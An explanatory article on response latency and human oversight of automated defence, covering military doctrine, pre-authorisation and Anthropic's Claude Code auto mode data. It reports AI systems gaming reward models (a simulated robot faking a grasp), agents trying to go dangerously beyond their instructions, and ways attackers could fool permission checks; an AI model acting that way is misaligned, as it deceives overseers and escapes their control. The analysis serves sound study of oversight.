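# Response latency and human oversight in automated conflict between AI systems

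## What response latency is and where humans enter it

Response latency is the time from the first detectable sign of an attack to the moment the defender's action takes effect. It matters in computer security and in weapons because software now does much of the attacking and defending, at speeds no person can follow. Many defending systems also have to wait for a person, keep within limits, or check their own work, steps that an attacker's system may skip. A safety constraint is any limit that people put on a system to keep it safe or lawful. A supervised system is an automated system whose actions a human must approve, or can stop or review. An unconstrained system acts without human approval or safety limits. People disagree about whether a supervised system must lose to an unconstrained one when the two fight, and much of the disagreement is about where in a response the time goes.

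### The parts of a response

A response has five parts. The defender detects that something is happening, interprets what it is, decides what to do, gets permission, and acts. Response latency lasts until the action takes effect, so it includes the seconds an interceptor missile spends in flight.

Suppose an intruder logs in to a company's network at night with a stolen password and starts copying files to an outside machine. The first detectable sign is an odd entry in the login records, and the right response is to disconnect the affected computer from the network. The times below, in seconds, are invented.

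| Part of the response | People do everything | Software, with a manager's approval | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the odd login | 300 | 2 | 2 |
| Interpreting it as a theft | 900 | 5 | 5 |
| Deciding to cut the computer off | 300 | 1 | 1 |
| Authorising the cut | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| Acting | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| Response latency | 1,800 | 250 | 10 |

When people do everything, approval takes up about an eighth of the half-hour, and nobody who wanted a faster defence would start there. Automation then shrinks the other four parts from 26 minutes to 10 seconds and leaves the manager's four minutes alone, so that approval becomes 96 per cent of what remains. Better computers hardly help after that. If the software became ten times faster, the latency with approval would fall from 250 seconds to 241, while the latency without it would fall from 10 seconds to 1. A delay that keeps its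 length while the machines on both sides speed up is a fixed delay, and the mathematical models of intrusion give it a large part. (Four minutes of approval need not mean four minutes of thought, of course. Most of it may pass before anyone looks at the screen.)

Response latency does not include the time an organisation takes to buy and approve its equipment, although officials also call that "delay". On 28 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, his memorandum is meant to get tested systems approved in days or weeks and does not change the rules on using them in operations. A base is worse off while it waits for counter-drone equipment, but that wait is separate from response latency because it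 begins long before any drone appears.

### Boyd's loop

Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who in the early 1970s described fighting as a repeated cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. Orienting means making sense of what one has observed, using experience and expectations. A side that completes the cycle faster than its opponent can keep changing the situation before the opponent has understood it. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that software can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but that the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. Boyd's cycle has no separate step for obtaining permission, although choosing an action and authorizing it can fall to different people at different times.

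The main limit of the loop as a model is that cycle time doesn't measure whether a side has understood the situation correctly. TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015), a post on a computer security blog, rejects "the faster side wins" as a summary of Boyd for roughly this reason. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* gives the example of a side that spends months persuading its opponent that an attack will come at a certain place, and then attacks somewhere else. The opponent normally has the faster loop, but now it acts quickly on a false belief. The Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* also acknowledges that some scholars find it hard to apply Boyd's ideas beyond the cockpit, to campaigns and strategy. A large organisation observes, plans and acts all at once rather than in sequence.

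### Three arrangements for human control

With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to approve each consequential action. The Altius, a drone from the US arms company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and could carry out a whole mission by itself. In practice, the operator must still make the final decision to engage or abort, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, which relies on a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive. If such a drone were defending something, the time the operator took to decide would be part of the response latency every time.

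With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Since 1980, the US Navy has deployed the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships from missiles and aircraft at close range. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that an operator normally controls the gun directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track and engage. In that mode, the operator adds no time to the response unless he intervenes. Whether he can intervene usefully depends on the engagement window, the time between detecting an incoming weapon and the last moment at which the defender can stop it. When the window is shorter than the time the operator needs to notice a mistake, he can't intervene in time to correct it.

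Pre-authorisation is permission that people give before a conflict for defined actions under defined conditions. Aegis, the US Navy's system for linking a warship's radars to its missiles, works partly this way. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the mission before each deployment. The board decides how the system should behave in its semi-automated and fully automated modes, and prepares a set of "packages" that the captain can activate. People still exercise judgement, probably with more care than they could manage under fire, but they do most of it before the response time begins. Pre-authorisation also combines easily with a human on the loop, who can watch the system carry out what the board approved.

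Official terms match these arrangements only loosely. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines "semi-autonomous" weapons as those that engage only targets an operator has selected. "Operator-supervised" weapons select and engage targets themselves, but an operator can step in and end the engagement. Just Security treats the two categories as roughly equivalent to "in the loop" and "on the loop", but the semi-autonomous category also includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on their targets after launch without further approval. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, and it does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote it, points out that those words never appear in the document, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

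Horowitz would drop the language of loops for autonomous weapons altogether, which is understandable, because whether a human is in the loop can depend on where the loop is drawn. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics and AI, gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that a pilot launches and that then guides itself to its target. There is a human in the loop if it includes the launch, but not if it includes only the flight. The same machine can also change category. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) quotes the legal scholar Brian Cox on a system that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop, as the operator prefers. For latency, it is more useful to ask when the person decides, because a decision made before the first sign of attack adds nothing to the response time, while a later one adds however long the person takes.

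US policy is moving toward involving humans later and less. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April. The new doctrine anticipates a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. It adds that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, so the doctrine is better evidence of what planners expect than of current practice.

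### Four ways a constraint costs time

The obvious delay is the wait for a person, and it occurs outside weapons systems too. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to software functions critical to security or safety. An AI system might write a fix for a security hole within a minute of finding it, but the fix then waits until someone has reviewed it.

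Software checks are much quicker, unless they find something that a human has to review. Before a defending system cuts off a computer, a second program might look up whether the machine runs a hospital ward. According to the Bloomberg story, targeting experts have suggested a similar check, which would automatically compare proposed targets with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a human to review. If a check takes a tenth of a second and sends one case in fifty to a reviewer who needs 240 seconds, the average delay is about five seconds. But forty-nine of the fifty cases take a tenth of a second each, and the other takes about four minutes. An attacker who learns what triggers a review can try to trigger one and delay the response to his attack.

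Sometimes a constraint rules out an action, and the system has to find an alternative. The Department of Defense requires weapons to complete engagements within the time and area their commanders intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from its operator, which may mean waiting for a person. Similarly, a network defense system that may not touch machines outside its own network cannot shut down the server an attack comes from, and has to block the connections one by one as they arrive. A language model that refuses to write attack code may also refuse a defender who needs some to test a repair, and the defender will then have to write it himself.

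Of the sources of delay, extra deliberation by the model has the least evidence behind it in the military literature. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it acts takes longer the more it writes, and some of that reasoning may concern whether the action is permitted or wise. Feldman and colleagues argue that in an exchange of blows "any reflective thinking slows down the action, exposing vulnerability", but they are drawing an analogy from unarmed combat between people and took no measurements. They also observe that a good fighter trains until complicated sequences become reflexes. If a model can acquire good judgement in training in the same way, it need not reason everything out in the moment.

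As computers improve, software checks and deliberation take less time, as do detours that consist of more computing, but waiting for a person does not. A system can therefore be heavily constrained and still respond quickly if none of its constraints requires it to wait for a person.

### Aligned and supervised are different things

An aligned AI system tries to do what its human principals, the people it acts for, want it to do. Whether it is also supervised depends on what the people around it are in a position to do, so a system can be aligned but unsupervised, or supervised but not aligned.

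A supervised system may have the wrong aims, and supervision then protects people only if the supervisor can tell. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a human in front of a machine does not by itself make the machine safe, because people tend to trust automated systems even when the evidence contradicts them. The Cipher Brief article gives a non-AI example. Microsoft had engineers in China maintain US government cloud systems and hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the engineers' changes. The escorts often did not understand what they were entering. Supervision of this kind still adds delay but provides much less protection.

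Kahn uses aircraft carrier launches to illustrate the opposite case, a machine that does what people want without their direct control. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. This is only an analogy for alignment, since a flight computer has no aims in any interesting sense, but it does show people giving up direct control because they have good reason to trust the machine.

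Supervised systems are slow because they wait for people, but it doesn't follow that aligned systems are slow. An aligned system that nobody supervises might still stop to ask a question if its principals would want that, but alignment does not in itself require it to. An unconstrained system may or may not be aligned. People currently supervise AI systems because they cannot yet verify what the systems are aiming at, and much of the delay comes from that uncertainty.

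### What people disagree about

Writers on the subject disagree on three questions. The first is whether oversight adds delay. In the invented timeline it adds four minutes, but it would have added none if the manager had settled the matter the week before.

Waiting for the manager's approval changes the outcome only if the intruder would finish copying the files during the wait, but not before the ten-second automated defence could have stopped him. If he needs one minute, waiting for approval loses the files. If he needs two hours, the defence stops him even after the wait, and if he needs five seconds, the defence is too late even without it.

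Without the delay, software that can cut off a computer in ten seconds can cut off the wrong one just as fast. When automated systems on both sides react to each other at that speed, a conflict may start or grow without anyone deciding that it should, which is known as accidental escalation.

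## The view that oversight slows a system and the slower side loses

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, gave a blunt version of this view at a defence forum in December 2023. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he said, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. People could watch what the AI was doing, he allowed, but they would lose if they tried to intervene, because an AI acts so much faster than a person. The argument behind the remark has three premises and a conclusion:

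1. Overseeing an automated system adds to its response latency.
2. Some rivals will not accept that delay.
3. When automated systems fight each other, the difference in latency decides who wins.
4. Therefore supervised systems will lose, or their owners will stop supervising them.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the argument as it stands, because oversight may add too short a delay to change the result, and a rival's system may be worse at everything except speed. Kendall answered the second objection by predicting that AI would be more accurate than people as well as faster. In July 2026 he treated accuracy as a condition, telling a roundtable to "let the AI do it" once an AI decides better than a person whom to kill, but adding that one had to be confident of that. According to Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026), he wants the Air Force to get that confidence from testing.

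Writers on AI safety make a more general version of this argument, as a warning rather than a recommendation. Once an AI makes better strategic decisions than people do, an AI that need not consult humans can act faster than competitors under closer supervision. Companies and states in a race then have a reason to let their systems act alone. High-frequency trading already works this way, though only within the narrow range of actions its algorithms can choose from. While people still make better strategic decisions than the AI, the benefit of consulting them may outweigh the harm from the delay.

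### The person as the slowest step

The article in The Cipher Brief that applies Boyd's loop to AI is mainly about cyber defence. Software tools now find security flaws and write repairs for them, then send each repair to a person for review. If an adversary's AI can build an attack on the same flaw within minutes, the article argues, the review is in some settings "the step that ensures we lose". For planning, logistics and most other defence work, it supports having people continue to make the decisions.

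Its main figures come from the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between a flaw's disclosure and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell below a year around 2021 and below a day in 2026, so defenders have less time to repair known flaws. But these figures relate to response latency only indirectly. Slow review of repairs leaves a network exposed for longer, but it does not delay the response once an intruder is inside.

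Francis deSouza, who runs security products at Google Cloud, said at the RSAC security conference in March 2026 that having a human in the loop on many defence processes is "just too slow when you have an agentic attack", meaning an attack that AI agents carry out. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) also quotes Emma Smith, Vodafone's head of security, who agreed with him, but her reasons were scale and the fact that her company relies least on controls that depend on human behaviour. PayPal's head of security, Shaun Khalfan, said that his company had already stopped using human-led defences in "some high-confidence use cases".

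Others at the conference were less ready. Erez Yalon of the security firm Checkmarx thought most organisations were too immature to hand their security to an AI. David Boda of Nationwide Building Society would not let an agent lead his defence today, but he sees it as his job to make that possible because organised crime will use the technology. These are informed opinions, but deSouza's company sells automated defence. None of the speakers IT Brew quotes gave a figure for how long human approval takes, so PayPal's change of practice is better evidence than anything said about speed on the panel.

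### Rivals who accept fewer limits

The Pentagon has long worried that rivals will refuse to wait for human approval. Robert Work, Deputy Secretary of Defense under Obama and then Trump, said while in office that "authoritarian regimes" might like weapons that act independently, because such weapons leave the power to act with a handful of leaders. In the same remarks, carried by the NZ Herald, he said the United States would delegate authority to machines only for things that go faster than human reaction time, "like cyber or electronic warfare". The reason he gave for authoritarian regimes' interest has more to do with obedience than with speed. A ruler who distrusts his officers has a motive to exclude them from a decision, but he may well want to make it himself, which also takes time.

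The Cipher Brief article says, cautiously, that adversaries "may not accept the same ceiling" on speed. It also asserts that they are moving towards machine speed faster than the United States, but the systems it names that can find flaws on their own, such as Anthropic's Mythos and Google's Big Sleep, are American. It gives no information about the approvals that Chinese or Russian systems need.

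The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, describes a real intrusion that comes closer to evidence. An AI found the flaws, exploited them and collected passwords, and humans stepped in at only a handful of decision points. Even these attackers left some decisions to people, which may have put them at little disadvantage because an undetected attacker, unlike a defender under attack, can choose when to pause.

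Others besides autocracies and criminals are willing to let a weapon choose its target. In the 1990s Israel built the Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and attacks radars by itself, and later sold it to China and others, according to the Center for Public Integrity. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) take seriously the possibility that the attacker might be an AI that answers to nobody. Such an AI could spread to any server it hacked, pay people with stolen money and manipulate others. An aligned defensive AI would have to obey the law, because its controllers are liable for it.

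How much the law restricts a defending AI would depend on what kind of body runs it. An AI working for a security company could do little outside its client's own servers. An AI police force would have wider powers, but only within its own state's territory and after the attacker had broken a law. An AI army or secret service could act abroad but would risk escalation. An AI that had taken over the functions of a state could presumably do anything the constitution allowed, which would raise the question of its democratic legitimacy.

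Waiting for an attacker to commit an offence delays the defender, but most of these legal limits remove options rather than slow the defender down. The legal argument therefore supports the claim that constrained systems are at a disadvantage, but only part of that disadvantage is latency. The defender also has lawful money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities, and otto.barten and Martin leave open which side gains more. Their post, written with help from AI, contains an argument but no measurements.

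### Deadlines and errors

The clearest support for the claim that time decides the outcome comes from missile defence, where the deadline is physical. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, has described a case in which the United States has only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, he told senators that a space-based interceptor in Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, would have to hit the missile within 90 seconds of its launch, before it separates into decoys and several munitions. A person who needed two minutes to approve the shot would be too late, however good their judgement.

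Michael chose a case in which a mistake would do little harm. In a podcast reported by SecurityWeek, he said that a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what he was aiming at, but that an autonomous counterattack would be low risk "because it's in space". The military is developing procedures that allow different levels of autonomy for different levels of risk. This position is narrower and more defensible than Kendall's, since it leaves room for slow decisions where a wrong shot would kill people.

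The same scenario came up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which limits what customers may do with its models. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that in December 2025 Michael asked Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, about a scenario in which Anthropic's models could help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States, and that Amodei's answer outraged him. A supplier's limit on use need not use up any of the 90 seconds if both sides agree beforehand on what it permits, but having an officer telephone the supplier to find out could use up all of them.

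A fast response also has to be correct. The Center for Public Integrity describes researchers in Singapore whose computer network processed 1.2 million images in 90 seconds, or 0.000075 seconds per image. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to something they see. The network identified the objects correctly 58 per cent of the time. A defence that misidentified two in every five targets would shoot down many friendly aircraft, and it would not win by being thousands of times faster than a person.

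### How supervision might disappear

Another version of the argument holds that fear of being slower is enough to drive automation, whether or not the slower side would really lose. Sensors and drones produce more information than commanders can follow, so commanders use AI to interpret it and suggest what to do. Their forces then act faster, which leaves the other side less time to decide, so it automates more of its own decisions. This makes war faster still, which increases the need for AI. Leaders on both sides may understand that a malfunction could now start a war, and may prefer that everyone automated less, but they hand over control anyway because they don't trust the other side to hold back.

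Work's exception for things faster than human reaction covers more weapons as weapons speed up, so the rule can loosen without anyone rewriting it. By 2019, after leaving office, he was asking "at what point is the human an impediment?" and telling the Center for Public Integrity that people could not keep up with war at machine speed and would have to delegate.

Delegation can also happen under a human's nose. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, argues that the mismatch between machine speed and human thought turns people on the loop into rubber stamps. An essay in War Room (2026), a publication of the US Army War College, expects overloaded decision-makers to start bundling decisions together to relieve the bottleneck. The Cipher Brief article points to Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of targets in Gaza. According to press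 reports, junior operators under pressure to strike quickly approved names that they had no time to check. The article calls review of this kind, like that of Microsoft's digital escorts, the worst of both options. That is a third outcome, which the choice between losing and giving up supervision leaves out. (How bad it is for latency is less clear. A person who approves everything without reading it is at least quick.)

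Militaries have reasons besides speed to remove people from decisions. Grey and Segerie (2025) agree in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that pressure to match the pace of AI-driven warfare gradually erodes human decision-making. They also describe militaries that want weapons able to keep fighting when an enemy jams the link to the operator, and that want large numbers of cheap drones. A drone that has lost its link cannot get approval, however quickly its operator could respond. A growing number of autonomous weapons therefore doesn't by itself show that human approval was too slow.

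### The Department of War's memorandum

Something close to the speed argument is now official US policy. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth approved an AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) issued as a memorandum to its senior leaders. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

He was mostly concerned with the speed of buying and fielding technology. He wanted the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. His list of "blockers" to remove includes contracting, hiring, and test and evaluation. One of the seven projects he started, Agent Network, does concern AI in battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and he ordered measurements of "operational cycle-time" for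 all seven. But he did not say how long an operator may take to approve a strike, or that operators should stop approving strikes. He also did not define "alignment". He may have meant it as AI researchers do, but in a memorandum about bureaucratic obstacles the word could just as well refer to agreement between offices.

Other officials' statements about speed have the same double meaning. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," Michael said in remarks quoted in Fortune's *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (2026), and he promised that the department would match the velocity of the AI industry. When Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, he complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A military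 can act on these statements by adopting a new model within 30 days while still requiring an officer to approve every shot.

The memorandum does remove one kind of safety constraint, the usage rules set by suppliers, while leaving legal limits in place. It calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and it gives officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services. The Department of War's stated reason is that suppliers should not restrict lawful operations. It did not claim that suppliers' rules slow systems down.

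A report published on 14 October 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, gives some evidence of how the Pentagon supervises its AI projects. The auditors surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the principles are not binding. The findings look more like neglect than a decision that oversight had become too slow.

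### What is a claim of fact, and what would test it

All three premises are factual claims, and most of their support so far comes from statements by people who believe them. A test of whether oversight adds time would run the same system against the same attacks with and without oversight and compare the response latencies. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates control from oversight and divides control into the kind people exercise beforehand and the kind they exercise in real time. Only what people do in real time can delay a response, so the test has to specify the kind of oversight. It also has to compare the slowest responses as well as the average, because the slowest cases are the ones that matter to an attacker.

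It is harder to find out what rivals will accept. Speeches about AI supremacy don't reveal whether a rival's air-defence officers must approve a launch, and states keep their operating rules and combat settings secret. Cyber intrusions leave better evidence, since investigators can sometimes see from the timing of commands where an attacker stopped to wait for a person. Even then, investigators would need to know why a rival had removed people from the process before concluding that it did so for speed.

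Useful evidence on whether latency decides who wins would come from contests in which the two sides differ in latency and little else. The comparison should include the attacker's speed and the defender's wrong actions. If it leaves out the wrong actions, the fastest system will look best even if it shuts down hospitals by mistake.

Randall Degges of the software company Snyk told IT Brew how a company could find out what a human reviewer contributes. The company logs every decision its AI makes, asks a person whether they would have made the same one, and considers removing the person as agreement approaches 100 per cent. This measures agreement, not accuracy, and a log of ordinary weeks will contain few of the attacks that matter most. But it would at least give the company a figure to weigh against the delay caused by human review.

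The conclusion is partly a prediction that owners will stop supervising systems that keep losing. One could check this against records of who removed an approval step and what reason they gave, as Khalfan did for PayPal. Measurements of latency can't settle whether owners should remove the step, because that depends on how many wrongful deaths or wrecked networks one would accept for a faster defence. In the speech where he said that humans in the loop would lose, Kendall also said that laws are enforced against people, not machines, and that someone would have to answer for what the AI did.

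## The view that oversight can be done ahead of time

Kendall's claim that a human in the loop will lose applies to people who intervene while a system is fighting. But much of what makes a system safe happens earlier, when developers train and test it and its owners decide what it may do. On a second view, alignment requires money and months of work beforehand but adds very little delay once an attack has begun. A rival who skips that work may field a system sooner and more cheaply, but the system won't necessarily respond faster.

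This view allows oversight to take time, as long as it doesn't delay the response. For each decision that a person now makes during a response, its supporters have to find a way to make the decision beforehand, leave it to software, or postpone it until afterwards. Any decision they can't handle in one of these ways still causes a delay, possibly at the worst moment.

### Deciding earlier or later

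The manager in the invented timeline could have avoided the four-minute wait by authorising the software a week earlier to cut off any office computer that sends a lot of data to an unknown address at night. Warships and network defences both use this kind of pre-authorisation.

Oversight ahead of time is difficult because the overseer has to foresee the case. A rule about office computers doesn't cover the machine that controls the door locks, and an attacker who knows the rule will look for whatever it leaves out. A broader rule covers more, but it also permits actions that she would have refused if asked.

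She could also let the software act first and review its decision afterwards. The review still takes four minutes, but the intruder is locked out during that time. If the software was wrong, she reconnects the computer, and the company has lost a few minutes of one employee's work. A system can also disconnect the computer immediately but wait for her permission before erasing the disk.

Reviewing an action afterwards works only if someone can undo it. Reconnecting a hospital monitor doesn't make up for the alarm it failed to send while disconnected, and nobody can recall an interceptor once it has hit the wrong aircraft. Someone who wants the company's computers offline could also imitate a theft on each of them so that the defence disconnects them.

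### Predicting what an overseer would approve

Neither method helps much when an action is irreversible and nobody foresaw the situation. To act at once, a system would have to predict what its overseers would say. Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor, and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, propose training systems to do something like this, which they call "supervised delegation".

They contrast a delegate with a tool, which its user directs through a fixed set of controls, and with a fully autonomous AI, which pursues its own goals for as long as it runs. A delegate makes and carries out decisions by itself, but only within a task that someone has given it, and it has no lasting goals outside such tasks. A delegate defending a network could choose how to keep intruders out, but it would not take over the attacker's servers to make the network even safer. It would also obey if its principal told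 it not to do something, even if it believed it understood the principal's interests better than he did.

Most of the supervision in this proposal comes after the delegate has acted. Users rate what it did, including whether it went beyond its task, and developers use the ratings to train later versions. Judging whether an action was within a task is much easier than judging its long-term consequences. But training can take billions of steps, far more than people can rate, so developers train a reward model to imitate the human ratings and use it to supervise most of the training. Tallinn and Ngo also discuss automating more of the work by having AI delegates supervise other delegates, though they describe this as speculative.

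The attraction for anyone worried about latency is that the system has learned its overseers' judgement before the fight begins. A simple calculation shows when it should rely on that judgement instead of asking. Let *p* be the probability that the overseer would approve an action, *D* the cost of waiting for the answer, and *H* the harm from an action that the overseer would have rejected. If the overseer always judges correctly, the system does better to act at once when

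(1 − *p*) × *H* < *D*.

If a wrong action does 100 times as much harm as the delay, the system should act alone only when it estimates a more than 99 per cent chance of approval. If a faster attack makes the delay ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to 90 per cent. The system will therefore request approval less often when time is short, as supporters of this view want. But an attacker who can make a situation look more urgent than it is can also get the system to request approval less often.

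The calculation also needs an accurate *p*, and Tallinn and Ngo give several reasons to doubt that one is available. In experiments with reward models, once people stopped supplying new ratings, systems eventually found behaviour that the reward model scored highly but people did not want. In another experiment, people rewarded a simulated robot for grasping a ball, and it learned to put its claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp. Training on approval can therefore teach a system to get approval without doing what people want. The problem gets worse as systems improve, because people find it hard to rate moves they could not have thought of themselves.

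These objections concern trust, not speed. But if people respond to them by requiring approval for each action again, the delay returns.

### Asking a person only in rare cases

Suppose a system asks a person about one action in 1,000 and waits 600 seconds for each answer. That one action waits ten minutes, and the other 999 don't wait at all. The average delay is misleading because it is only 0.6 seconds an action (600 ÷ 1,000), which few defenders would mind.

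A response usually takes more than one action. If the system asks at random, a response of 50 actions has about a 5 per cent chance of including at least one wait, and a response of 1,000 actions has a 63 per cent chance. About 95 per cent of 50-action responses have no delay and the rest are delayed by at least ten minutes, for an average of 30 seconds.

A sensible system will ask about drastic or unfamiliar actions, which are also the ones most likely to decide a fight. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is decisive, and that half of the system's questions are about decisive actions. The system still asks about one action in 1,000, and the average delay is still 0.6 seconds. But it asks about half of all decisive actions, so the average delay on those is 300 seconds. The average over all actions therefore understates the delay on decisive ones by a factor of 500.

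The people who answer the system's questions can also run out of time. A system that takes ten actions a second and asks about one in 1,000 produces a question every 100 seconds. If each question takes a person 600 seconds of work, six people must always be on duty to keep up. If the system becomes ten times faster and still asks about one action in 1,000, it needs 60. A defender with a fixed staff therefore has to let the system ask about a smaller share of its actions as it speeds up, or accept a growing queue.

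A system can reduce the effect of slow human responses by carrying on with other work while it waits, so that only the actions that depend on the answer are late. It can also ask as soon as it detects that a drastic step may become necessary. Neither measure helps if the engagement lasts 90 seconds and the answer takes ten minutes.

### How coding agents ask for permission

The best public data on reducing requests for human approval comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs commands on its user's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", in which a second model makes most of these permission decisions, the default for new sessions on several of its plans.

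Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that uses all the methods covered so far. A fixed list allows tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and users can add their own narrow rules. The agent may edit files inside the project without a check because the user can review and undo the changes later. Other actions go to a classifier, a model that judges whether the user has authorised them. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, and writes out its reasoning only if that answer is to block. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program asks a person what to do. If it has no way to ask anyone, it stops, which would be a serious drawback if the agent were defending against an attack.

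Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' real work. The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the reasoning step cut this to 0.4 per cent. But the full system let through 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to go dangerously beyond its instructions, though this sample is too small to give a precise rate. In most of the failures that the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change to some code has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. These errors matter because the method depends on predicting what users would approve.

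Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that human reviewers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Their refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They had none of their own files at risk in the test environment, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its product beats manual review.

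Data from ordinary use suggests that the carelessness isn't confined to testers. Users accepted 93 per cent of permission requests according to Anthropic's earlier account, and 97 per cent according to the one from August. Most requests are harmless, so careful reviewers would be expected to accept most of them too. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them before starting work. Some of those rejections must have been about taste or design rather than safety. Even so, people seem to contribute far more when they review a plan once than when they approve its steps one at a time, which is good evidence for moving oversight earlier.

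Pre-authorisation looks weaker in the same data. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules allowing certain commands. Many of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything, and Anthropic now suspends the broadest when auto mode is on. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether. People who pre-authorise to stop interruptions may not think about what they are permitting.

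As users gain experience, they approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and the share rises steadily with experience. Anthropic's study of its users, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users interrupt the agent in 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent. In effect, they move from being in the loop to being on the loop. However, according to the study, some of them may simply be changing a default setting they never liked.

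All this shows that people will stop approving each action when it slows them down, and that those approvals may not have been worth much. It doesn't show what would happen in a conflict, where an opponent could use the delay. A programmer who waits ten minutes loses only that time. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and much of network defence consists of such changes.

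### What automated checks cost

If software replaces the human approver, the remaining delay is the time the software takes. Anthropic has published better figures for how much computing its checks use than for how long they take. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes models that screen conversations to stop people from tricking an AI into giving dangerous help. These classifiers increased the computing needed to run the AI by 23.7 per cent and the share of ordinary requests it refused by 0.38 percentage points.

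A check that runs alongside the model on other chips may cost money without delaying the answer. Even if all the extra computing did delay the answer, a response that took the model 10 seconds would take about 12.4 seconds, while the manager's approval would still add 240 seconds.

The computing overhead has since fallen. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines a small classifier with a linear probe, a very simple test of the AI's internal activity. On conversations related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the combination could be harder to defeat than the small classifier alone while using a hundredth of the computing. This saving is relative to the small classifier, so the full 23.7 per cent overhead did not necessarily fall a hundredfold.

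There is less evidence on how auto mode affects time. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns of a possible "small impact" on action latency but gives no figure. Removing the person matters more than this delay. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. This figure leaves out how long each interruption lasted, so it doesn't show a ninefold gain in speed.

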